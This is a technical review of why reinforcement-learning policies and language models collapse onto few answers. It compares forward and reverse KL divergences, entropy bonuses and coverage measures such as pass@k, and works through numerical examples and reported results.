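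*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that choose several moves at once, such as one for each player in a football team. Each round's target is the current policy multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and normalised. The forward-KL update trains the model to reproduce its own sampled actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. The reverse-KL update uses PPO's clipped loss at each step of the diffusion process.

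In the full 11-a-side football game, reverse KL won 99.4% of matches and forward KL 98.1% after a billion steps of training. After only 100 million steps, reverse KL won no matches and forward KL won 68.5%. Forward KL also generally scored higher than reverse KL on ten Atari games with the same training time.

The policies behaved in the opposite way to what their labels suggest. Ma and colleagues describe reverse KL as more exploratory and forward KL as prone to collapse when β is poorly tuned. They attribute the faster learning under forward KL to its small β, which quickly made the policy almost deterministic, while clipping slowed the reverse-KL policy. The forward-KL method also optimised a bound instead of the exact divergence. These results show that β and the form of the update can matter more than the direction of the KL divergence, even when the policy is flexible.

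### Shared weights restrict a language model

A softmax can represent any distribution over the next token after one prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Zucchet and Linderman study the effect of sharing weights in a small model. Each context has a random list of 128 numbers, which a shared set of weights turns into probabilities for 64 tokens. The model has 8,192 weights, but with 2,048 contexts the target distributions contain about 129,000 independent probabilities, far more than the weights can match.

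When there were few contexts, the trained model had almost the same entropy as the target with either direction of KL. With more contexts, forward KL raised the entropy above the target's and reverse KL lowered it, but reverse KL also raised it once there were too many contexts or the target distributions became too spread out.

For forward KL, the increase follows an exact rule. Multiplying all the weights in the final layer by a common factor scales every logit. At a forward-KL minimum, a tiny change of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

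E_π[log π] = E_T[log π],

averaged over contexts. The left side is minus the policy's entropy. The right side is minus the sum of the target's entropy and the forward KL. Therefore, again averaged over contexts,

H(π) = H(T) + KL(T‖π).

Minka's example of two binary variables that are always equal follows the same rule. The target's entropy and the forward KL are both 0.56, and they add up to the forward-KL fit's entropy of 1.12. The reverse-KL fit always gives the pair of 1s, so its entropy is zero.

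The filtered reference is even harder to represent, because it is a distribution over whole answers. To sample from it one token at a time, a model would need these probabilities:

T(token | prefix) = ref(token | prefix) × s(prefix + token) / s(prefix),

where s is the probability that the reference will finish correctly from that point. The model would thus have to predict the reference's chance of success after every partial answer. Dymetman cites earlier work showing that, even with some simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered reference. Concentrating on a single correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to make one token likely at each position.

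### A small β favours accuracy over breadth

If the policy family misses the target, training has to choose between imperfect policies. Any gain in accuracy then wins once β is small enough, however much breadth the policy gives up. In Dymetman's five-answer example, the narrow policy (98% correct) overtook the broad one (93% correct) once β fell below about 0.064. The same switch appears in the reverse KL from each policy to the target:

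| β | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 6.75 | 2.53 |

As β falls, the target's probability of wrong answers shrinks exponentially. Each percentage point of wrong answers in a policy adds roughly 0.01/β to its reverse KL, so once β is small enough, the broad policy's five extra points outweigh its better coverage and reverse KL favours the narrow policy. Forward KL from the filtered reference favours the broad policy, at 0.07 against 0.91 for the narrow one.

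Dymetman presents the step from this comparison to collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He illustrates it with his three-token task, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference produces a correct one about 35% of the time. This time the policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token directly when it chooses the last.

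Dymetman computed every probability exactly and trained the policy from the reference for 8,000 steps at each β:

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0): 37%, with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0): 63%; (1,1,1): 20%; (2,2,2): 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0): 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0): 99.6% |

The filtered reference has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly half its probability to the six correct sequences that do not repeat a single token. Training on eight random references produced the same pattern of rising accuracy and falling entropy.

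The restricted family explains much of this loss. In a bigram model, the last token depends only on the middle one, so a policy that is always correct can use only one first token with each middle token. It can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. The best forward-KL fit covers more of them, but it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. Under either direction, a policy in this family cannot be both highly accurate and as broad as the filtered reference.

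The experiment was designed to show the effect of a restricted family, but the final step of the collapse, from three sequences to one, came from the path of training. A bigram policy could keep (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in the reference's proportions by always copying the previous token. This policy would be as accurate as one that always gives (0,0,0) and have a smaller penalty, so it would score higher at every positive β. Training did not reach it, just as training did not reach the filtered reference when Dymetman used a model that could represent it.

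### What training reaches in a limited time

*SelecTKD* (2025) proves that both directions lead to the target when training can adjust every token's probability freely. They can take very different amounts of time to get there. Consider a softmax policy with two equally good actions and a target of (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the training time (learning rate times steps) that exact gradient descent needs to raise the rarer action's probability to 0.4:

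| Starting probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 630 |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 39,000 |

Reverse KL has no other minimum here, but its gradient on a very rare action is small. Training on the penalised reward multiplies that gradient by β, so a β of 0.04 makes recovery another 25 times slower at the same learning rate. A flexible policy can therefore stay collapsed throughout an ordinary training run, even though its family includes the target. The natural gradient removes this problem and would reduce the time in the last row from 39,000 to 3.5.

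Language-model distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, is a more direct test. The teacher supplies the target, so researchers can compute either divergence at each token without rewards. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that training behaves very differently under the two directions when the vocabulary is large and the student is much less capable than the teacher.

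Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student on mathematics problems with three larger teachers. They varied the KL direction separately from whether the student or the teacher generated the text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the direction had two to three times as much effect. Each result comes from a single run, but the loss and data were otherwise unchanged, so this is better evidence than the diffusion and flow comparisons that direction matters in a language model.

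The effect of the direction also depends on the length of training. In their small model with shared weights, Zucchet and Linderman used a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Early in training, entropy fell gradually as the divergence moved towards reverse KL. After 40,000 steps, it dropped abruptly at a certain point in the family. A short run can therefore suggest that entropy changes smoothly with the divergence when a long run would show a sharp drop.

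The effect can also build up when the target moves. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information about the task. This information makes the teacher's answers less varied. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model this way on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL because each student became the basis for a less varied teacher. Entropy also collapsed under a divergence midway between the two directions when the teacher was copied from the latest student, but not when the teacher was a slowly updated average of past students.

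Which direction works better depends on the measure and on what happens after distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained a 546-million-parameter student from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher. The student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, where lower is better. Forward KL has an advantage on this measure because it minimises cross-entropy with the teacher.

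*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) instead measured accuracy on mathematics problems and found that reverse KL was consistently better during distillation. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and answers of up to 4,096 tokens, the reverse-KL student scored about 45% on the MATH500 benchmark and the forward-KL student about 40%. The researchers then trained both students further with GRPO. The reverse-KL student, which began this stage with much lower entropy, fell to about 36%, while the forward-KL student rose to about 45%.

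## How a collapsed policy stops exploring

One likely reason the reverse-KL student got worse under GRPO is that GRPO, like most policy optimisation, trains on answers sampled from the policy itself. Once a policy stops sampling an action, its training data contain no new evidence that would raise the action's probability again, however good the action is.

### The chance of finding a dropped action

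Suppose an action has probability p and the policy draws K samples at each training step. The chance of sampling the action at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^(nK). The table uses K = 8, the number of answers per prompt in the language-model experiments of *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*.

| Probability of the action | Chance in one step | Chance in 100 steps | Steps for an even chance |
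|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 99.97% | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 55% | 87 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 7.7% | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 0.8% | 8,700 |

A hundredfold fall in probability, from 0.001 to 0.00001, turns a likely discovery into a very unlikely one.

A language model usually trains on the same prompt for fewer than 100 steps. The experiments just mentioned used each of their 10,000 problems twice, for a total of 16 answers per problem. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among those 16. Shared weights partly compensate, because a strategy that works on many problems can appear on any of them. With 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, a strategy that has a probability of 0.001 on every prompt appears in 40% of steps.

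Sampling the action once may not be enough either. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so in a group of eight, a rare correct answer scores zero if the other seven are also correct. With a policy that is right 99% of the time, this happens in 93% of the groups where the rare answer appears. If an answer instead earns more than the other seven, which all earn the same, it scores √7, or about 2.65, however small the difference in reward. GRPO can therefore recover a better action from a few samples, while one that is only as good as the policy's usual actions may appear several times without becoming more likely.

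### Whether the loss is permanent

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* calls collapse irreversible once an answer's probability p is far below 1/K, where K is the number of answers sampled per step. The expected wait before the answer is sampled is then about 1/(Kp) steps, which is 12,500 steps when K is 8 and p is 0.00001. During the wait, the answer's logit doesn't change while training raises the logits of more common correct answers, so the unsampled answer's probability keeps falling and the expected wait gets longer.

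The paper's 20-token experiment gives better evidence that the policy concentrates than that it cannot recover. In the runs with the most uneven start, the entropy among the three correct tokens ended at about 16% of its maximum. That leaves the two less likely tokens with roughly 4% of the probability on correct tokens, so a group of eight samples would still include at least one of them in about a quarter of steps. The claim that such a policy cannot recover depends on the sampling arithmetic, which applies only after the probabilities have fallen much further.

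In theory, the loss of a better action is not permanent, because a softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that training with the ordinary sampled gradient and a constant learning rate eventually converges to an optimal policy, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to learning rates of any size. Both theorems assume that training continues forever, and convergence may take far longer than any real run. They also don't rule out losing one of several equally good actions, since a policy that takes only one of them is already optimal.

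The guarantee depends on the update rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate as how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if that action is sampled every time. If this rate is too high, the policy can settle permanently on a poor action.

Suppose a policy has two actions, a poor one with a reward of 0.5 and a better one that it takes 10% of the time. The learning rate is 1, with one sample per step and no baseline. Under the ordinary gradient, each further sample of the poor action lowers the better one's probability by less than the last. The chance that the policy has not sampled the better action after n steps is about 9/(9 + n), which is 8% after 100 steps and goes to zero as n grows. The natural gradient divides each update by the sampled action's probability, so the better action's probability shrinks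 by about 40% each time the policy samples the poor one. It shrinks so quickly that there is a 77% chance the policy never samples the better action again.

The earlier result that the natural gradient preserves the odds between equally good actions holds for exact gradients, but with sampled gradients the same rule can lock the policy onto whatever it sampled first.

A language model can also stop attempting solutions that it could still finish if it started them. Zhou and Li tested this in the Countdown number game. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, then examined groups that the PPO-trained model rarely entered. Without help, the model completed a solution from the chosen group in 1.8% of attempts. Given only the first number and operation, it succeeded in 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for an earlier checkpoint given the same help. Training had almost doubled the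 model's ability to finish these solutions while nearly eliminating its attempts at them. The model would have earned reward from these solutions if it had sampled their openings.

### Committing before the values are right

In algorithms with a critic, the policy can drop a good action because the critic undervalues it. This can happen early in training, when the critic has had little data and its action values may be badly wrong. The target then gives the action little probability, and the policy learns to avoid it. Because the policy rarely takes the action, the critic gets little data to correct its estimate. Chan and colleagues suggest that reverse KL makes this worse by quickly cutting actions that look poor, while forward KL narrows the policy more slowly.

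Reverse KL can also suppress an action much faster than it restores it, as a two-action softmax policy shows. If both actions start at probability 0.5 and the critic undervalues the second by 5β, the target gives the second action only 0.7%. Reverse KL pushes that action's logit down with a slope of 1.25, and forward KL with a slope of 0.49. If the critic's error is corrected after the policy has reached this target, so that both actions have equal value, reverse KL pushes the logit back up with a slope of only 0.033, while the forward slope is again 0.49. The downward slope under reverse KL was therefore almost 38 times the upward one. Multiplying the divergence by β would change both slopes but not their ratio.

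Forward KL would still have removed the action if the wrong estimate had lasted, because both directions of KL fit the policy to the same mistaken target. But forward KL leaves more time to correct the estimate than reverse KL does, and the policy responds faster once the estimate is corrected.

With Gaussian policies, forward KL also widens the policy to cover separate peaks. In the continuous version of Switch-Stay, Chan and colleagues found that forward KL produced policies with larger final standard deviations than reverse KL at every β. At β = 0, the difference came from the set-up, which represented the best action as a random point anywhere in the correct half of the action range.

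Chan and colleagues used their Misleading Maze to test whether the extra width helps a policy find something better. An agent moves continuously through a maze with two exits. The near exit ends the episode and gives a reward of 1,000, while the far one gives 100,000. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and hitting a wall gives −10. The agent can learn about the larger reward only by passing up the smaller one and exploring further. They trained Gaussian policies with 30 random seeds at each β and counted how often the policies reached each exit.

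Over two million steps, the results depended strongly on β:

| β | Far exit | Near exit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Forward KL reached it more often | Forward KL reached it more often |
| 10 and 100 | Forward KL reached it more often | Reverse KL reached it more often |
| 1,000 | About the same | About the same |

The middle row supports the hypothesis most clearly. Policies trained with reverse KL settled on the near exit more often, and found the far one less often, than those trained with forward KL. At low β, policies reached the near exit orders of magnitude more often than the far one, so forward KL alone did not solve the exploration problem.

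Forward-KL policies that often reached the far exit still moved very randomly, even after two million steps at a β of 100. Chan and colleagues suggest lowering β over time so that the policy explores first and becomes more precise later.

The two methods also estimated their gradients differently, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. In the discrete maze, where a softmax policy could represent several peaks, there was no clear difference between the methods. This suggests that much of the extra exploration in the continuous maze came from the Gaussian's poor fit to its target.

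### Forward KL cannot see what the policy never samples

Forward KL should penalise a policy for missing a mode. But the usual estimate, as *SoftCVI* (2024) describes for variational inference, only reweights samples from the model being trained. A mode with no samples therefore has no effect on the estimate.

The earlier Gaussian example shows how large the error can be. The policy sits on the right-hand peak and misses the left-hand one, which holds 40% of the target's probability. The true forward KL is 12.1. But the policy almost always samples actions near the right-hand peak, where the target's density is about 0.6 times the policy's. After normalisation, all the samples have about the same weight, and the estimated divergence is log 0.6, or −0.51, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. The estimated gradient is close to zero, so training would barely change the policy, just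 as if it fitted the target well.

The missing 12.6 nats come from samples that the policy would take at most about once in a billion draws. The estimate would be correct with infinitely many samples, but in an actual run it contains almost no information about the peak the policy has lost. Forward KL estimated this way can still keep a wide policy wide, as it did in the Misleading Maze, because such a policy continues to sample both regions.

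Soletskyi and colleagues found the same problem in a more expressive model, a normalising flow. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) compared flows trained with reverse and forward KL on a physics problem whose target has two modes. As the modes moved apart, the reverse-KL flow, trained on its own samples, dropped one, and its estimates of physical quantities got worse. The forward-KL flow kept both, but it trained on samples from the target, which a reinforcement learner usually lacks. The experiment therefore supports using forward KL with outside data, but provides little evidence about forward KL estimated from the policy's own samples.

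### What an entropy bonus can and cannot do

An entropy bonus rewards randomness without requiring samples from the target. For a softmax policy, the gradient of a bonus with weight β with respect to an action's logit is −βπ(a)[log π(a) + H(π)]. With two actions, this is about 0.2β when the rarer one has a probability of 0.1, but only 0.0001β when it has a probability of 0.00001. The bonus can therefore slow an action's decline while the policy still takes it fairly often, but it does very little once the action has almost disappeared.

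Added randomness also affects every step, including those the policy already gets right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution needs an unusual opening, which the policy tries 0.1% of the time, followed by 100 routine steps, each of which it gets right 99% of the time. The policy finds the solution in 0.037% of attempts. Now suppose more randomness doubles the opening's probability to 0.2% but lowers the accuracy of each routine step to 98%. The chance of finding the whole solution drops to 0.027%, so the policy is less likely to get the reward that would reinforce the opening.

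Experiments with language models mostly agree that simple entropy bonuses help little:

- *POPE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. Neither an entropy bonus nor looser clipping solved the exploration problem, and looser clipping made entropy grow out of control.
- *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tried four strengths of entropy bonus. The best raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 points over GRPO, and two of the four lowered it. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus alone drives the update and pushes the policy towards wrong answers too.

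One response is to sample uniformly among the few tokens that the model gives the highest probability. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that entropy bonuses often produce incoherent variety. If a good token ranks fifth with a probability of 0.1%, sampling uniformly from the top five raises its probability to 20%, but tokens ranked lower have no chance of being sampled.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) examined which parts of an answer leave room for alternatives, using 20 moderately difficult problems for each of two Qwen models. When the researchers restarted wrong answers from places where the model was confident, the new attempts tended to be wrong too, while more alternatives remained at places where it was uncertain. The paper therefore proposes concentrating penalties on confident decisions in failed answers, which leaves the uncertain ones free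 to vary. The sample is small, but the results give a reason to treat parts of an answer differently, which a uniform entropy bonus cannot do.

### Collapse at constant entropy

In some models, a policy can collapse without any change in policy entropy. At each step of a flow-based image generator, a network computes a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise whose size is fixed in advance. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width, and training changes only the mean. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the entropy of each step therefore stays constant however much the pictures change. In the paper's training runs, the pictures became less varied while this entropy stayed the same.

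In a one-dimensional example, the initial noise is positive or negative with equal probability. At first, the network sends positive noise to a mean of 2 and negative noise to a mean of −2, and the final step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. After training, the network sends all initial noise to a mean of 2. The outputs around −2 have disappeared, but the final step has the same entropy as before. An entropy bonus on the steps would have had zero gradient throughout training.

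Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to reverse KL. They describe each update as moving the policy towards a target, the old policy multiplied by the exponential of the advantage, and say that unexplored modes drop out of this target. But the formula keeps every mode that still has any probability under the old policy. Unexplored modes are missing only from the sampled version of the target, so the evidence supports the source of the data as a cause at least as much as the direction of the divergence.

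Their remedy adds a reward term for "perceptual entropy", which is the variety in the features that an image encoder extracts. It improved the balance between quality and diversity on two image models. The principle also applies to text. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) warns that answers can use different tokens and still mean much the same thing.

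### Bringing in actions that the policy no longer takes

Stored data preserve evidence from actions the policy once took, but they can't help with actions that were never recorded. In the Misleading Maze, both methods learned from a buffer that could hold a million past moves, so in a run of 500,000 steps, a single visit to the far exit stayed available to the critic until the end. The rehearsal method in *The Choice of Divergence* does something similar for language models by training on correct answers collected before reinforcement learning began.

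Sampling from the reference policy can reintroduce strategies that the current policy rarely uses. In ARMOR, Huang and colleagues replace one answer in each group with a correct answer from the reference, called an anchor. If 5% of the reference's correct answers to a prompt use a certain strategy, there is a 99% chance that at least one anchor uses it in 100 steps on that prompt. If the strategy's probability under the current policy had fallen to 0.001%, that policy would have a 0.8% chance of producing it in the same number of steps.

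The usual clipping would waste much of this information. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.00001 under the current policy and 0.01 under the reference. With a clipping range of 0.2, a positive update stops once the token's probability reaches 0.000012. ARMOR instead clips the ratio between two mixtures of the policy and the reference. If the reference's share of the mixture is one eighth, the limit rises to about 0.0003, 25 times the usual limit.

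Adding anchors stopped the decline in accuracy on competition problems, which a KL penalty had only delayed. Accuracy measures exploration only indirectly, though. The method also skips prompts on which all the policy's own answers are correct, even though ordinary gradient steps concentrate a policy most on problems it almost always solves. Its reference is a checkpoint from late in training, which Huang and colleagues periodically replace with the current policy, so the anchors will lack any strategy that the checkpoint has already lost.

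Exploration bonuses for rare answers, such as dividing the reward by the answer's frequency, are much better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. They strengthen the update towards an answer after the policy samples it, but they do not make the first sample more likely. At a probability of 0.1, an answer appears in 57% of groups of eight, so a bonus has many chances to reinforce it. At 0.00001, it appears in one group in 12,500, so even a hundredfold bonus would usually have no effect.

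Changing the prompt can change what the policy samples. If an instruction raises a neglected strategy's probability to 20%, the strategy will appear in 83% of groups of eight samples. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains on a mixture of 13 to 35 prompt templates that ask for different styles of reasoning. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, its best checkpoint averaged 45.2% across five benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GRPO. Without matching rewards for following each template's requested format, the model did not follow the instructions and its performance still collapsed early.

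Instructing a model to explore may also fail if training has already finished. Zhou and Li found that asking a trained Countdown model to try other methods did not recover the solutions it had lost.

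## What trained language models lose and which changes restore it

Zhou and Li could count the solutions their model had lost because a solver can list every solution to a Countdown problem. Nobody can list all the correct proofs of a theorem, so most studies of language models measure coverage with pass@k. They then change the divergence, the target or the updates and check whether coverage recovers.

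### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

The usual estimator of pass@k needs only one batch of answers per problem. Sample n answers, with n at least k, and let c be the number of correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. Researchers average the result over the problems in a test.

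Suppose a model answers each of two test problems 20 times. Before training, it gets the first problem right 10 times and the second 2 times. After training, it gets the first right 19 times and the second 0 times.

| k | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% |
| 8 | 83% | 50% |

The trained model is better for a user who allows one or two attempts and worse for a user who allows three or more.

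Pass@k on a single problem depends only on how often the model solves it. A model can therefore collapse onto one correct answer and still have a pass@k of 100% at every k, as long as it always gives that answer. Pass@k over a set of problems falls only if the success rate on some problem falls, for example because the model now uses one method even on problems where that method fails. A fall in pass@k is therefore indirect evidence of collapse onto some of the good answers.

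### How far coverage falls below the starting model

Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model already trained to follow instructions, had some of the largest losses. In *The Choice of Divergence*, training it with GRPO to write database queries raised its single-attempt accuracy on the Bird benchmark from 42.4% to 58.5%, but lowered its pass@16 from 75.0% to 67.7%. The trained model levelled off at about 75% by 256 attempts, roughly what the starting model achieved in 16.

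Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, trained the same Llama model on mathematics. Its average pass@64 on five benchmarks fell from 59.7% at the start to 46.2% after GRPO.

A similar loss occurs when models write formal proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, then tested it on 200 unseen theorems. The GRPO model did much better than the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. With 256 attempts per theorem, the GRPO model failed on 24 theorems that the starting model could prove, and proved only 3 that the starting model could not. On one problem the researchers examined closely, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical.

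In the newest result, Duan and Thomson (2026, *ROAM-GRPO*) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Between 5,000 and 6,000 steps of GRPO, pass@1 rose from 65.6% to 69.7% while pass@16 fell from 91.0% to 89.0%. That drop is 8 of the 400 test problems, measured from the peak during GRPO training rather than from the starting model. It shows that coverage began to fall late in training, but not that the model lost abilities it started with.

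In other experiments, training improved success over many attempts. Park and colleagues found that GRPO raised average pass@64 from 63.5% to 65.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 68.4% to 69.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In *The Choice of Divergence*, the 7-billion-parameter model's average success within 8 to 64 attempts rose from 65.4% to 67.7%.

The difference between the Qwen and Llama families may come from how much each had left to learn. GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy by about 20 points for Qwen but by less than 1 point for Llama. A large rise in success rates can outweigh the coverage lost on some problems.

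Even for the same model, papers report losses on different benchmarks. In *The Choice of Divergence*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost coverage on both years of AIME, a US school competition with 30 problems a year, and gained on every other benchmark. Park and colleagues found gains on both years of AIME and losses on the other three benchmarks. Even before training, the model's pass@64 on AIME 2025 was 56.7% in one paper and 34.7% in the other. Differences in how researchers prompt and sample a model can evidently affect its score more than training does, so a trained model's score means little without a starting score from the same set-up.

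### Why entropy, distinct answers and pass@k disagree

Entropy can fall without any loss among the correct answers. For a prompt with accuracy ρ, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* splits the policy's entropy into

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ·H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ)·H(wrong answers),

where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, at most 0.69. In the paper's experiments, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones. Suppose the values are 120 for wrong answers and 40 for correct ones. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from about 97 to 57. The correct answers are exactly as varied as before.

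The number of distinct answers depends on what counts as a difference. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* measures the share of equations in a correct answer that appear in none of the model's other correct answers to the same problem. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO reduced this share from 0.182 to 0.154, but raised average pass@64 by 0.2 to 2.1 points on all three models tested.

ROAM-GRPO had nearly the opposite effect. When the model already solves a problem reliably, this method prompts it for a second solution using a different approach and trains on the result. On MATH, the correct answers included 0.25 more distinct methods per problem than with GRPO, as counted by a language model judge. But peak pass@16 was slightly lower, at 89.8% against 91.0%, and single-attempt accuracy after 6,000 steps was 14 points lower. The extra methods mostly solved problems that the model could already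 solve.

On a harder test, Omni-MATH, switching to ROAM-GRPO after 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO gave a peak pass@16 of 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Duan and Thomson note that pass@16 fluctuated afterwards. Comparing each run's best checkpoint on the test set favours unstable runs, so the true gain may be smaller.

Variety and coverage go together in some settings. Among Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean models, those whose proofs used a wider range of lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

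### Changing the divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* compares several penalties on the Llama model trained to write database queries. The Bird benchmark tests the task the model was trained on, and Spider is a different query benchmark.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
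| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward-KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal, all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird but kept 5 points more coverage on Spider. In mathematics training, forward KL also beat the reverse-KL penalty in average success within several attempts, by 4.8 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

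The forward-KL runs also used different data, since they rehearsed stored correct answers to prompts that the starting model had nearly mastered. This rehearsal seems to matter a great deal. In the last row of the table, extending it from a quarter of the prompts to all of them raised Bird pass@16 above the starting model's score but lowered single-attempt accuracy by about 5 points.

A test of intermediate divergences comes closer to isolating the effect of KL direction. Moving from near reverse KL towards forward KL raised Spider pass@16 from 80.1% to 83.6%. But with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, raising β from 0.01 to 0.2 raised it almost as much, from 80.8% to 84.1%. Divergences can differ in strength at the same β, so some of the apparent effect of direction may be due to strength.

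DMPO's results are weaker evidence about coverage. Li and colleagues tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short tours, and scored each solution against near-optimal ones. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 38.4%. The reported gains were 2.0% on mathematics and 2.3% on unrelated tasks. Shorter tours suggest better exploration, but the score does not measure whether the model kept several good tours. DMPO also flattens the target and uses squared error instead of forward KL, so its gains are weak evidence about the effect of KL direction.

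The α-divergence experiment on Lean is cleaner because the target is always the filtered reference. The table shows how many of the 200 test theorems moved between categories. A theorem is "lost" if the starting model proved it at least once and the trained model never did, and "gained" if the reverse is true. A theorem is easy if the model proves it in at least 80% of attempts.

| Training | Lost | Gained | Became easy |
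|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 24 | 3 | 81 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 16 | 6 | 68 |
| α = 0.25 (nearer forward KL) | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 34 |

Moving towards forward KL cut the number of lost theorems from 16 to 3, as the usual explanation predicts. But adding an ordinary KL penalty to GRPO, which still fits the policy in the reverse direction, cut it from 24 to 3. With either change, far fewer theorems became easy for the model. The model with α = 0.25 had the best pass@256, so forward KL may have some advantage, but the ordinary penalty restored most of the lost coverage without it.

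### Changing the target

In the simplest test of MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the task of answering 1 or 2. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up giving a single answer, while many runs with MARA gave both answers almost equally often and still earned nearly the full reward. Replacing the penalty KL(π‖ref) with KL(ref‖π) did not prevent ordinary training from collapsing onto one answer, while MARA worked with either penalty.

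Open-ended writing is a harder test because no checker can determine which answers are good. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests, using a second model to provide the reward, then tested it on creative questions with a different reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, so RLOO without MARA is the closest baseline.

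| Training | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, KL(π‖ref) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL(ref‖π) | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved every measure except variety of meaning, which the researchers calculated from text embeddings. Every trained model scored lower on this measure than the starting model, and MARA scored no higher than the baselines. Ordinary training also raised the variety of wording, so measuring wording alone would have shown no collapse.

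The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the rise from 3.88 to 4.14 could be chance. The rise to 4.62 is less likely to be chance, but it came from a run that also reversed the penalty, and the table has no RLOO run with the reversed penalty for comparison.

### Changing the updates

Inverse probability scaling has the largest reported gains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tests it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of questions with many valid answers that can all be listed. The model, Gemma-3 4B Instruct, proposes causal graphs that fit observations, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit data. The recovery rate is the percentage of valid answers that appear among the model's samples.

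| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical formulas | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

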